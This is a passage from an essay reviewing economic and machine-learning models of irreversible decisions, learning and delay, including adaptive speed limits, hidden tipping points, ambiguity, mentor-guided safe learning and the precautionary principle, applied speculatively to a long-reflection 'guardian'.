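Faster progress can also be a reason to delay full deployment. If expected quality rises to 2.4 instead of 1.8, the pilot's value increases to 0.726, but deploying now is still worth only 0.016. This result depends on how well a system installed today can be upgraded. With expected quality at 1.8, if upgrades gave that system 80 percent of the improvement, deploying now would be worth 0.358, more than the pilot.

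Tewari's model leaves out harm to anyone outside the company, so it can't show whether a pilot is safe for society. That is a problem when the company running the trial doesn't bear all the damage.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both kinds of learning in one model. At each date, a firm decides how far, if at all, to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back down. Scaling up further is always better for society if the technology is good and always worse if it is bad. The firm learns as it scales up and as time passes. The two can interact, since a side effect may become visible only after enough people have used the technology for long enough.

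A regulator wants to steer the firm, but the firm knows everything the regulator knows about the technology and may know more. The firm is also more willing than society to take risks, either because it gets a large share of the gains or because it bears little of the harm. The regulator doesn't know exactly how much more the firm knows or how much more willing it is to take risks.

Koh and Sanguanmoo's solution has three steps:

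1. The regulator works out how it would scale up the technology if it were running the firm itself, using only what it knows.
2. It turns this plan into a cap. At each date the firm may go up to the cap but not beyond it, and pays no tax or fine for anything below it.
3. As the regulator learns more, whether from the technology's use or from the passage of time, it revises the plan and the cap moves accordingly. Good news lets the technology grow faster, and bad news can stop its growth altogether.

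They call this an adaptive speed limit because it restricts how much the technology can grow in each period.

Suppose a firm can use a technology at any scale from 0 to 10 in each of two periods, and there is a 25 percent chance that the technology is dangerous. In each period, a unit brings society a benefit of 1 if the technology is safe and a harm of 2 if it is dangerous, but the firm bears only a quarter of that harm. Everyone will learn whether the technology is dangerous before the second period if the firm has been using at least one unit. A regulator running the firm would start with one unit and then go to 10 if the technology proved safe. The regulator therefore caps the firm at 1 in the first period, and in the second at 10 after good news or 1 after bad news. Without a cap, a firm that knew no more than the regulator would start at 10.

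| Policy | Society's expected payoff if the firm knows no more than the regulator | Society's expected payoff if the firm knows the truth from the start |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | 5 | 15 |
| Adaptive speed limit | 7.25 | 8.25 |

A policy's worst-case guarantee is the lowest expected payoff society could get from it, whatever the firm knows and however much it likes risk. In the example, the speed limit guarantees 7.25, while having no limit guarantees at most 5.

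No policy can guarantee more than 7.25, because the firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, and then society can't do better than the regulator's own plan. The harder part of the proof is to show that the speed limit never does worse than 7.25. Under the limit, the firm can depart from the regulator's plan only by going more slowly. Since the firm is keener on risk than society, anything that persuades it to slow down is reason enough for society to want the same.

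The cap can make society worse off. If the firm already knew the truth, society would get 15 without the cap and only 8.25 with it, because the cap would hold back a technology that the firm knew to be safe. The guarantee also holds only on average, so it doesn't rule out a bad result. If the firm doesn't know that the technology is dangerous, society still loses 4 from using one unit of it for two periods. And the regulator needs to know the 25 percent, because the method protects it against ignorance about the firm but not against being badly wrong about the technology.

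Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that the speed limit is time-consistent, which means that at no point, even after the firm has done something unexpected, could the regulator switch to a policy that would be at least as good for society in every case and better in some. A promise to keep the cap at 1 for both periods is not time-consistent. If the trial showed that the technology was safe, the regulator would want to break the promise, and a firm that foresaw this might change its behaviour to influence the next policy. If the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee against uncertainty about both the firm's knowledge and its preferences.

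This property would be useful to a reflection guardian, which could hardly bind its successors for centuries. A rule that each new generation of officials would want to keep anyway doesn't need to bind them. But Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say where the limits should be, who should set them or how to enforce them. Their model also has only one firm, so it leaves out racing between rivals.

Slow growth may also help by giving people time to make the technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their results still hold if a bad technology can become good over time, for example through safety research, and if this takes longer once the technology is widely used.

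In retrospect, they consider the 2023 letter's call for a pause premature, because more powerful AI systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them up has taught people a great deal. The scaling is a clear case of learning by doing, but how strongly the lack of harm supports their view depends on how soon any harm would have become visible.

### When nobody sees the line being crossed

A small trial is a good way to learn only if the damage stays in proportion to the trial. Suppose developing a tenth of the site in the first example might ruin the rest as a habitat, perhaps by diverting a stream. The trial would still be better than developing everything at once if the chance of ruining the rest were below 37.5 percent. But this assumes the authority would notice the damage before making its next decision.

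*Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models people who choose a level of activity at each moment. Their past activity adds up to a stock that never falls, like a pollutant that never breaks down. There is no danger until the stock passes a tipping point, after which there is a constant hazard rate of a catastrophe that would end all further benefits. People know how likely the tipping point is to be at each level of the stock, but they can't see when they cross it. The growth of the stock, the crossing and the catastrophe are all irreversible.

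The only evidence people have is that the catastrophe has not happened yet. This evidence is stronger the longer ago the stock grew. Suppose several countries each raised their stock to the same level in a single burst, with an even chance of crossing the tipping point. Beyond that point, the hazard rate is 5 percent a year. No country has had a catastrophe.

| Years since the increase | Chance of surviving this long if past the tipping point | Chance of being past it, given survival |
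|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 49% |
| 10 | 61% | 38% |
| 40 | 14% | 12% |

A country that expanded forty years ago has good evidence that it is safe, but one that expanded last year has almost none, because it would probably have survived the year whether or not it was safe. This is a serious problem for any activity that keeps growing quickly. If the stock doubles every year, half of it is always less than a year old, so a long record of safety covers only much smaller amounts.

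Guillouet and Martimort find that three forces determine the best level of activity. One, which they call an irreversibility effect, is that people should hold back while the tipping point may still be ahead, to delay crossing it. This differs from the effect Henry described because it would exist even if everybody knew exactly where the tipping point was.

The best policy becomes more cautious the longer people survive, because survival gives them more reason to think that the tipping point is still ahead of them. They therefore have more to protect and should reduce their activity further. Guillouet and Martimort call this pseudo-learning because people have not observed where the tipping point is.

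The remaining force works in the other direction. As the stock approaches the highest level at which the tipping point could be, people become almost sure they have already passed it. Caution then has almost no benefit, so activity should rise towards the level people would choose if they ignored the future.

In one of their numerical examples, the careless level of activity is 2. If people know that the tipping point lies ahead at a stock of 10, they should start at about 0.6. If they think there is a 90 percent chance that they passed it before they began, they should start at about 1.85. But after surviving for about five years, they should be less active than people who knew all along that the tipping point was ahead. The final rise in activity before the stock reaches 10 is negligible in this example, where the tipping point has only two possible positions. If the tipping point could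 be anywhere in a range, activity should return to the careless level by the top of that range.

The final rise depends on assuming that activity beyond the tipping point does no further harm and that people can't reduce the stock. If more activity would increase the hazard rate again, or people could still retreat to safety, being almost certain that they had gone too far would not be a reason to carry on. The rise also disappears if people notice the crossing as soon as it happens, because they should then remain cautious until they learn that they have crossed.

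### Catastrophes that arrive late

Liski and Salanié (2019), in *Tipping points, delays, and the control of catastrophes*, model a catastrophe that begins when a stock passes an unknown threshold but strikes only after a random delay. They mention the example of an "extinction debt", in which people break up a habitat and some of its species die out decades or even centuries later. People can reduce the stock, but they cannot cancel a catastrophe that has already begun. Reducing the stock may still limit the damage if the damage depends on the size of the stock when the catastrophe strikes. Liski and Salanié compare this to a skater on thin ice, who will be better off close to the shore when the ice breaks.

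After a rapid increase in the stock, the best plan may therefore be to reduce it for a while. In one version of the model, each unit added to the stock brings an immediate benefit of 1 and increases the eventual damage by a fixed amount. If it is likely enough that a catastrophe is already on its way, people should reduce the stock as fast as they can and wait. Once they have survived long enough to be more confident that none is coming, they should increase the stock again and then hold it steady.

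For the countries in the table above, suppose that each unit of stock adds 6 to the damage, that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range, and that the stock is halfway along that range. Once a catastrophe has begun, it strikes at a rate of 5 percent a year. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a country should cut back if the chance that a catastrophe has begun but not yet struck exceeds 30 percent. The countries that expanded one and ten years ago should cut back, but the country that expanded forty years ago need not.

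Delay may also lead people who discount the future to experiment more, because a later catastrophe counts for less today. With the same figures, each unit of future damage counts for about 56 percent of its full value. Liski and Salanié say that delay makes people less cautious overall if the damage doesn't depend on the stock, but their 2019 draft leaves the proof unfinished. This effect would be small for a guardian that barely discounted the future. Without discounting, people should retreat once the chance of a coming catastrophe exceeds about 17 percent.

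Trials can still be useful when harms are slow to appear, but people have to wait after each one. A programme that expands in steps, with pauses long enough for harms to appear, combines learning by doing with learning by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit could work this way, because a regulator that expected a side effect to take ten years to appear could hold the cap constant for ten years. But a regulator with no idea how long the harm would take to appear couldn't tell when it had paused long enough.

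### The case for a cap that nobody can move

Some governments have instead adopted limits that stay the same for a fixed time, whatever anyone learns. For example, Switzerland voted in 2017 to ban genetically modified crops for four years. Martimort and Guillouet (2020) used an earlier version of their model to defend such limits in *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency*, although the limits seem wasteful because they prevent people from using new information.

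They argued that a fixed cap makes sense only if it settles a conflict between the people who make the rules and those who later decide how much to do. If everybody knows where the tipping point is, or would notice crossing it, later decision makers want to follow the original plan, so a cap only postpones benefits. If nobody can see the crossing, later decision makers may want to do more than the original plan allowed, and a fixed cap at the start can be better than none. They proved that it is better if activity would otherwise start high and fall as the stock grew, which happens when the tipping point is unlikely to be close to the starting point.

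The conflict arises because each decision maker in this version looks only at the size of the stock, not at how long people have survived with it. In *Acting in the Darkness*, the decision maker keeps track of both and has no reason to depart from the original plan. So the argument for a fixed cap is strongest where officials are likely to forget or ignore how the present situation came about. That may be a realistic worry about an institution meant to last for centuries, but good records would be a less drastic remedy than a rule that nobody could change.

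### When everyone waits for somebody else

A trial that would be worthwhile for society may never take place. *Gradual Learning from Incremental Actions* (Laiho, Murto and Salmi, 2025) studies irreversible decisions by many people who learn from what the others do. People who act now have less information to go on, but those who wait can learn from their experience before deciding. As Guillouet and Martimort summarise the result, people act too late because they ignore the value of the information their own actions would give others.

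Suppose ten wine growers are each thinking of replacing their old vines with a new variety. Whoever goes first can expect to lose 3, but the result will show all ten whether the variety suits the region, which is worth 1 to each. A single trial would make them better off by 7 in total, but the grower who ran it would be worse off by 2, so they all wait and nobody finds out.

Rivals racing for a single prize have the opposite problem, because each fears coming second. People left to themselves therefore tend to act too early when the first to act mainly takes something from the others, and too late when the others mainly learn from whoever goes first.

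A reflection guardian with only the power to block actions could do nothing for the wine growers. Some questions in a long reflection may be like theirs. For instance, people may not find out whether they would want to live in a radically different kind of society until somebody has tried it. A guardian would then need the power to commission small trials and compensate the people who bear their costs. It would also have to choose trials whose harm would stay local and show up early, and some of the most important questions may not allow such a trial.

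## Deciding without reliable probabilities

People who screen plants at a border can estimate how many will become invasive by using the record of thousands of earlier imports. There is no such record for a kind of action that has never been taken. One expert might put the chance of lasting harm at 1 percent and another at 30 percent, and decision-makers would have no good way to choose between the two estimates.

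Economists call this situation ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished it from risk, where people know the probabilities. The usual illustration, from Daniel Ellsberg, uses two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Most people choose to draw from the first urn when a red ball wins a prize, and most also choose it when a black ball wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn explains both choices, because people who expect it to hold fewer than 50 red balls should choose it when black wins.

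In a common model of this behaviour, the decision maker has a set of plausible probabilities instead of one, and judges each plan by whichever probability in the set is worst for it. In the earlier yes-or-no example, acting was worthwhile if the probability of irreversibility was below 10 percent. Someone who could only place it between 1 and 30 percent would therefore wait, while someone who had narrowed it to between 1 and 8 percent would act. Only the top of the range matters here, so the decision depends on whoever sets that upper limit.

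### Ambiguity about an investment

*Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty* (Nishimura and Ozaki, 2002) applies this model to a firm that owns a patent and must build a factory to use it. Its simplest case has the same structure as the widget factory that costs 800, where the widget price next year will be either 150 or 50. The table compares an increase in risk with an increase in ambiguity.

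| What the firm believes | Build now | Wait a year | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds of 150 or 50 | 300 | 386 | 86 |
| More risk: even odds of 160 or 40 | 300 | 436 | 136 |
| Ambiguity: a 40 to 60 percent chance of 150, otherwise 50 | 200 | 309 | 109 |

In the last row, the firm judges both plans as if the chance of the high price were 40 percent. Extra risk makes the opportunity more valuable and ambiguity makes it less valuable, but both strengthen the case for waiting. Pessimism lowers the value of building now more than the value of waiting, because a firm that waits won't be stuck with a factory if the price falls.

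Ambiguity can therefore change the decision. A firm sure of a 90 percent chance of the high price should build now, because building is worth 700 and waiting about 695. If it thought the chance was somewhere between 80 and 100 percent, building would be worth 600 and waiting 618, so it should wait.

Nishimura and Ozaki also worked out the case with no deadline, in which profits follow the kind of random path that McDonald and Siegel used. Ambiguity about the path makes the firm assume a lower trend. For example, a factory might cost 100, with a discount rate of 4 percent, a volatility of 0.2 and no trend in profits. Without ambiguity, the firm should build once profits reach 8 a year, which makes the factory worth 200, twice its cost. If ambiguity leads the firm to assume that profits will shrink by 2 percent a year, it should wait until they reach about 9.5 a year.

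On the pessimistic forecast, however, a factory earning 9.5 is worth only about 158. The firm therefore invests when the factory is worth about 1.6 times its cost, down from 2 times, even though it waits longer. A decision maker who used the pessimistic forecast and still demanded twice the cost would wait for profits of 12 a year, which is too cautious even for the worst case.

### When ambiguity shortens the wait

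The factory's owner still faces ambiguity after building, but in other decisions, acting ends it. For example, an unemployed worker who accepts a job at a fixed wage no longer has to wonder about later offers. In another paper, Nishimura and Ozaki found that ambiguity makes such a worker accept a lower wage and stop searching sooner.

*Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise* (Miao and Wang, 2004) explains why the two results differ. Ambiguity about what will happen during the wait makes waiting less attractive, and ambiguity about what will happen after acting makes acting less attractive, so the effect on timing depends on which is larger.

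In one of their examples, a project costs 145 and is worth 100 today, and its value rises or falls by half in each of two periods. The investor counts a payoff one period away at a fifth of its value. If the project's value rises to 150, investing then gains 5 for certain. If it rises again to 225, investing gains 80. With even odds, waiting for the second rise is worth 0.2 × ½ × 80 = 8, so the investor should wait. If the chance of a rise might be as low as a quarter, waiting is worth only 4, and the investor should take the 5.

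Their formulas can also be used to compare two investors. Suppose a random amount between 0 and 100 becomes available each year, with every value equally likely, and a payoff loses 10 percent of its value for each year it is delayed. The first investor can pay 50, once, to receive that year's amount. The second can pay 500, once, to receive that year's amount and every later one. Both then come to give a small weight to the possibility that some unknown process might be setting the amounts, and they assume the worst case, in which it sets them at zero.

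| Weight on the unknown process | Figure at which to buy a single payment | Figure at which to buy the whole stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76 | 76 |
| 5% | 76 | 84 |
| 10% | 75 | 96 |

The first investor becomes slightly less demanding, because only the wait is ambiguous. The second becomes much more demanding, because buying the stream means depending on the unknown process permanently. If the weight reached 100 percent, waiting would have no value to either investor, and both would compare the cost with the worst-case benefit, as in the ordinary net present value rule.

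Closing a business works the same way. An owner with a firm offer for the premises should close sooner if future profits become more ambiguous. If the sale price is what's ambiguous, the owner should close later. A novel, irreversible action usually resembles buying the stream, because its effects remain ambiguous long after people take it. Ambiguity will therefore tend to favour delay, except when the action ends exposure to an ambiguous danger, such as permanently destroying the last samples of a virus.

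### Whether people behave this way

The evidence on people's actual choices is mixed. Izhakian and Yermack, in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Exercise of Employee Stock Options*, found that executives held their stock options longer when share prices were more volatile but tended to exercise them early when ambiguity was greater. This fits Miao and Wang's account if the executives sold the shares at once, because they would then have swapped an ambiguous future price for a known sum.

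A laboratory experiment had the opposite result. Della Seta, Gryglewicz and Kort (2013), in *Willingness to Wait Under Risk and Ambiguity*, offered people a project whose value grew steadily but which could vanish at any moment. The chance of this was either high or low, and in the ambiguous version participants didn't know how likely each was. Investing paid a known amount, so people who dislike ambiguity should have invested sooner. Participants waited longer instead. Della Seta and colleagues suggest that a dislike of ambiguity in simple lotteries may not carry over to more complex decisions, or that people respond differently to new information when the odds are ambiguous.

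They also point out that both earlier models assume that observation never reduces ambiguity. In their own model it does, because each moment the project survives is evidence that the rate is low. That seems more realistic for most new technologies. Research that narrowed the range for irreversibility from 1–30 percent to 1–8 percent would turn a decision to wait into a decision to act, and the models without learning leave out this effect.

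### Why trial and error fails

Another approach is to do without probabilities and work out how a decision maker could learn what is safe. Computer scientists study this problem for agents, programs that observe a situation, choose an action and then face the next situation. Most learning algorithms try every kind of action and see what works. Researchers judge them by regret, which is how much worse the agent does than some standard, and usually require only that *average* regret per round shrink towards zero. An agent can meet that requirement after any number of bad mistakes, if it can make up for them later.

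That isn't possible if one mistake can ruin everything. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has two actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. It can find out which is which only by trying one, and then it can't go back.

Some researchers avoid the problem by comparing the agent only with what it could still achieve from its current state. An agent in Hell performs perfectly on that measure, because every action there is equally bad. A guardian that judged a civilisation only by how well it used its remaining options would likewise ignore the options it had already lost.

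### Asking a mentor

The agent can avoid this problem if someone else already knows which actions are safe. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) models an agent that can, in each round, either act or ask a mentor, who then shows what they would do in that situation. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these chances is the chance of getting through all the rounds. The agent never observes these chances, so it can learn only from the mentor.

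The agent has two goals. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe across all rounds should come close to the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks for help should shrink towards zero as the number of rounds grows. The first goal is stricter than the usual one because small risks add up. An agent with a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe in each round has about a 37 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for a thousand rounds.

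Plaut and colleagues also need to assume that knowledge carries over between similar situations, which they call local generalization. If the mentor's action was right in one situation, using it in another can lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most *L* times the distance between the two situations, where *L* is a fixed number. Without some such assumption, an AI doctor that asked about one patient would learn nothing about the next.

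Plaut and colleagues proved that even with this assumption, the two goals are incompatible in general. In the worst case, an agent that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of rounds becomes almost certain to cause a catastrophe as the number of rounds grows, even if the mentor never would.

In a numerical example of their construction, situations lie along a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous. Knowing which action is safe in one section doesn't help with the next. With *L* equal to 1, a wrong action carries an average risk of only 0.0025 percent. The agent faces a million rounds and asks 1,000 questions, so it learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections. It has to guess in the others, which leads to about 450,000 wrong actions. Its chance of getting through them all is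 about one in 77,000.

The result is better if the mentor follows a rule that is simple enough to learn from examples, in a precise sense that theorists already use for ordinary learning. The agent must also know what general kind of rule it is. Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm that then achieves both goals. It combines two habits:

- The agent asks at random from time to time, and gives more weight to the candidate rules that match the mentor's answers. This limits how many mistakes it makes.
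- Before acting on its current best rule, it looks for a similar situation in which the mentor chose the same action. If it finds none, it asks. This limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

If an agent makes 100 mistakes and each adds at most 0.01 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, together they add at most 1 percentage point.

The agent compares each new situation only with those in which it asked the mentor, not with those in which it acted without asking. Otherwise, a long series of small steps, each resembling the last, could lead it far from anything the mentor had approved. A guardian that treated its own past permissions as precedents would run the same risk.

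### How much help the agent needs

The later paper by Plaut and colleagues tightened the limit on requests for help. Apart from constants, the share of rounds in which the agent asks is at most *T* to the power −1/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of features needed to compare situations. This share does approach zero, but it can do so extremely slowly:

| Features needed to compare situations | Rounds before the limit falls to 10 percent |
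|---|---|
| 1 | 10 thousand |
| 2 | 1 million |
| 5 | 1 trillion |
| 10 | 10²² |

These figures are worst-case guarantees, and an agent may need much less help in practice. They are reasonable for a program that makes simple decisions millions of times a day. But an institution that faces a few hundred momentous decisions, each differing from the others in dozens of ways, gains little from them and should expect to keep asking for help.

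In the same paper, Plaut and colleagues also required the agent to earn nearly as much reward per round as the mentor, since an agent could be safe and achieve nothing. They proved that it can do this while asking the mentor for help in a share of rounds that shrinks toward zero, even when some of its actions have permanent effects and nobody can reset it. The agent needs no prior knowledge of its environment, but it does need the mentor, a learnable rule and knowledge that carries over between situations.

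### Holding back when there is nobody to ask

A mentor may not be available, or there may be too many agents for people to supervise. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) studied an agent that can only act or abstain, and that already has a way of acting that works in familiar situations. Abstaining always yields zero and teaches the agent nothing about the action. Acting yields at most 1 but can do unlimited damage, and the possible damage grows as situations become less familiar.

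They proved that such an agent needs caution, because an agent that always acts in the first round, whatever the situation, can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. Many standard algorithms begin by trying every action at least once.

Liaw and Plaut proved that no algorithm, however cautious, can guarantee good results when every situation is very far from the familiar and acting is either always beneficial or always disastrous. The agent can find out which only by risking the disaster, but if it never acts, it may miss a benefit in every round.

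Their algorithm takes a middle course between these extremes. It draws a boundary around familiar situations and divides the area inside into small cells. The agent always abstains outside the boundary. Inside, it acts in each cell until even an optimistic estimate of the reward, based on the results so far, is below zero, and then abstains in that cell. The agent therefore learns by trial and error only where a mistake does limited harm.

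The boundary moves outwards as the number of rounds grows. If each unit of distance can lower the reward by 1, a mistake at the boundary lowers it by at most about 7 when the agent has a thousand rounds ahead, and about 14 when it has a million. The agent can risk the larger loss because it has more time to make up for it.

That reasoning would be dangerous for a guardian with a very long future to protect, because a longer future makes permanent losses worse, even though it is a reason to accept more one-off losses. Over a million rounds, a single loss of 14 hardly matters, but an action that lowered the reward by 1 in every later round would reduce the total reward by up to a million. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable over every time span, and they suggest studying traps that an agent can never leave.

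### Where the procedure breaks down

These results support a procedure in which a decision maker does what it knows to be safe in familiar situations. In unfamiliar ones, it asks a mentor who knows more, or holds back if there is nobody to ask. Unlike the rule based on *p*, this procedure works without an estimate of the probability of a disaster that has never happened, but it needs a competent mentor, a sound judgement of how similar a new situation is to familiar ones, and a safe way to abstain. Any of these may be missing.

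The agent is guaranteed only to do nearly as well as its mentor. If the mentor has a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent's chance could be about as high. Plaut and colleagues think that people should perhaps avoid a high-stakes application if no almost-safe mentor exists for it. In a long reflection, engineers might be good mentors on whether people could shut a machine down, but perhaps nobody yet knows enough to be a mentor on what is ultimately valuable. In that case, asking the most confident person available would only hide the lack of a good mentor.

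Similarity is hard to judge because people have to decide which differences matter. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on X-rays, one 3 millimetres across and the other 3.1. They look almost identical and usually carry about the same risk of cancer. But if the risk rose abruptly above 3 millimetres, an agent that compared spots only by size would treat the second patient like the first without asking for help. The opposite mistake is less dangerous, but an agent that treats irrelevant differences as important will constantly ask for help or abstain.

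The agent needs only a reliable way to notice that a situation is unlike those it has asked about, not a complete theory of which situations are alike. Even this is difficult. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut notes that researchers have widely studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs in tasks such as image classification, but have done less for agents, where the dangers are greatest. Tipping points are especially hard to detect because the step that crosses one may look just like the step before it.

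Finally, abstaining may not be safe. A surgical robot can decline to begin an operation, but it can't safely stop halfway through. The model also assigns abstaining a value of zero, which leaves out the losses that inaction can cause, such as illness that continues while people wait. When both acting and abstaining are dangerous and nobody knows better, the procedure gives no answer, and the decision maker has to compare the two dangers.

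### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is a better-known rule for acting without reliable probabilities. Under its weak form, adopted in the UN's 1992 Rio Declaration, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. Its strong form forbids any action that might cause serious harm until the action's supporters have shown that it is safe.

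The weak form of the precautionary principle is hard to dispute. It rules out treating a 5 percent chance of irreversible damage as zero, but leaves open how much people should give up to avoid that chance. The strong form is more definite because it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to act.

Sunstein objects that the strong form forbids every option, including doing nothing. A health authority that releases the malaria-blocking mosquito described earlier might damage an ecosystem, but if it doesn't release the mosquito, people will go on dying of malaria. Nobody can show that either course is safe, so an official who applied the strong form consistently couldn't choose either one. In practice, people avoid this result by noticing only the dangers on one side, usually those of the new technology.

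One reply is that the principle applies only to certain kinds of harm, such as a catastrophe from which society could never recover. It then yields a clear answer when only one option carries a realistic chance of such a harm. If the mosquito might destroy a continent's food supply for good, the authority should not release it, although malaria would continue. This version no longer forbids everything, but it needs a defensible line between harms that count and harms that don't. Malaria deaths are irreversible too, and their total could be enormous. This version also needs a minimum standard of evidence, since people can imagine a catastrophe from almost any action.

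The reply doesn't help if both options could lead to catastrophe. Rough ranges may still be enough to decide. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 to 0.5 percent from acting and 1 to 5 percent from waiting, acting is safer wherever the true figures lie in those ranges. But if the ranges are 0.1 to 2.5 percent for acting and 1 to 2 percent for waiting, someone who judges each option by its worst figure will wait, while someone who uses the middle of each range will act. More caution about catastrophe can't settle this disagreement, because both people are trying to avoid the same catastrophe.

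## How cautious a reflection guardian should be

Economists did not build these models for a guardian of all humanity. The algebra carries over, but what follows about the guardian is an inference that uses invented figures, and the economists did not prove it. The largest difference between the guardian's case and theirs is that a guardian would be waiting partly for people to change their minds about what is worth wanting.

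### Changing tastes and moral discovery

*Uncertain Future Preferences and Conservation* (Beltratti, Chichilnisky and Heal, 1998) models the nearest economic case. Planners use up a fixed stock of a resource, such as oil, without knowing how much later generations will want it. At some unknown date, the satisfaction people get from any given amount will be multiplied by a factor above or below one. If the factor averages one, the planners should use the resource as fast as they would if tastes never changed. Uncertainty about tastes is a reason to conserve only if they expect tastes to strengthen on average.

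Suppose two generations share a stock of 10, and each gets satisfaction equal to the square root of what it uses. The second generation's satisfaction is equally likely to be multiplied by 1.5 or 0.5. The best plan is still to give each generation 5. If the factor is instead equally likely to be 1.5 or 1, the first generation should leave about 6.1 for the second.

The spread alone makes no difference because the second generation will use up whatever it inherits, however much it likes the resource. News about its tastes can't change anyone's decision, so the news has no quasi-option value.

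The result is different when later people have a real choice. Suppose the preserved site is worth either 100 or 10 depending on what future people care about. If they were certain to value it at the average, 46, the authority should develop it now for 55. Since they might value it at either 100 or 10, the authority should preserve it, because later people can still develop it if they value it at only 10. Beltratti and colleagues also considered a resource that people value for its own sake, such as a forest they could either keep or use. Uncertainty can then raise or lower the amount worth keeping forever, depending on how likely people are to care more.

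Expecting people's tastes to strengthen has much the same effect as discounting the future less. *Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992), a Columbia University discussion paper, reports that under certain conditions the option value created by uncertain future preferences is equivalent to a lower discount rate. For example, if planners discount at 4 percent but expect people to value a forest 1 percent more each year, they should discount its benefits at roughly 3 percent.

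However, people's tastes can change without their having discovered anything. People who grow up without forests may not miss them, and a guardian that deferred to their indifference would be deferring to the effects of the loss. In *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, Eckerström Liedholm argues that we should want our descendants to be able to reverse what we do if knowledge keeps improving, but that we may not want them to have that power if their values will be worse than ours.

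A guardian would therefore need some way to tell learning from drift. In an interview that MichaelA collected, MacAskill suggests looking at whether people converge. If there is a correct moral view, he hopes that well-informed people with vast amounts of time would converge on it, and if they didn't, he would be more doubtful that one exists. But agreement is weak evidence if everyone has lived under the same authority and heard the same arguments. It would be stronger evidence if people had started from different views and reached the same answer independently.

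Some moral findings would clearly change a decision. *For A Deep Reflection*, an online essay defending a version of the idea, compares two theories of how to value a population. One adds up everyone's welfare, and the other adds up how far each person's welfare is above or below some critical level. Suppose a plan for settling space would create a trillion minds, each with a welfare of 1. If the critical level is 2, the plan is worth plus one trillion on the first theory and minus one trillion on the second. A guardian that blocked the plan could at least name the question it was waiting for people to answer.

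### If moral learning slows or never settles

Suppose a plan for settling the galaxy might contain a moral mistake that would cause a lasting loss of 100 units of value, and each century of delay loses 2. The first century of reflection has a 10 percent chance of exposing such a mistake, and each later century has half the chance of the one before. The first three centuries are worth the delay because they prevent expected losses of 10, 5 and 2.5. The fourth would prevent only 1.25, so people should go ahead after three.

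MacAskill accepts that some questions may never be settled and suggests a compromise in which different parts of civilisation pursue different values. One version would give each of ten billion people perhaps a thousand galaxies and let them trade. He doubts this is the best process, because if there is a correct answer, many people might miss it. But a compromise doesn't require anyone to discover the answer. Once people are fairly sure they can't resolve a question, they may still need time to negotiate, but waiting for an answer has no quasi-option value.

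Blocking actions may also slow the learning the guardian is waiting for. Larks (2022), in *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, worries that restrictions on physical progress could undermine people's rationality and their capacity for moral progress. Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, suggests that moral philosophy may have to take place in a lived setting. A commenter on *For A Deep Reflection* adds that errors accumulate when people reason for a long time without checking their conclusions against experience. An argument with 30 steps, each 97 percent reliable, has only about a 40 percent chance of being sound.

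These are reasons to think that we learn about morality partly by doing. If so, a guardian that forbade every new way of living could expect less useful information from waiting, which would weaken its case for delay.

### Whether later people would use what they learned

Preserving the site and deciding later is worth 64 only if the authority's successors act on what they learn. If they were certain to ignore it and develop the site anyway, waiting would be worth 40. The authority should therefore wait only if there is more than a 62.5 percent chance that its successors will act on what they learn.

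Successors could also do worse than ignore the news. If they preserved the site whenever it was ordinary and developed it whenever it was valuable, waiting would be worth only 22, and the chance of good successors would have to be above about 79 percent to justify waiting. Quasi-option value is never negative for someone who will make the later decision themselves, but it can be negative when someone else will decide.

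Longtermists give great moral weight to the far future. Some of them think that even people who doubt whether the future will be good should want to prevent human extinction. Their reason is that extinction is irreversible, whereas if humanity survives, its descendants can still decide whether to settle space.

Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, consider this option fairly weak. Our descendants would have to judge better than we do what settling space would be like, have good enough values, and be willing and able to hold back together. Failing any one of these conditions could make the option useless. If the conditions were independent and each had a 70 percent chance of being met, all three would hold only about a third of the time.

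They illustrate the problem with four equally likely cases, using made-up values for settling space:

| Correct moral view | Indifferent people in control | Good people in control |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding bad outcomes matters most | −100 | −10 |
| Creating good outcomes matters too | −5 | 100 |

Good people would hold back in the top right case, raising its value from −10 to 0 and the average from −3.75 to −1.25, so the option is worth 2.5. The option doesn't change the top left case, which lowers the average by 25, because the people in control there don't care. In a fuller model, where the value of the future had a 90 percent chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, Brauner and Grosse-Holz put the option's value at 0.07. They still favour preventing extinction, partly because the same efforts tend to promote peace and cooperation.

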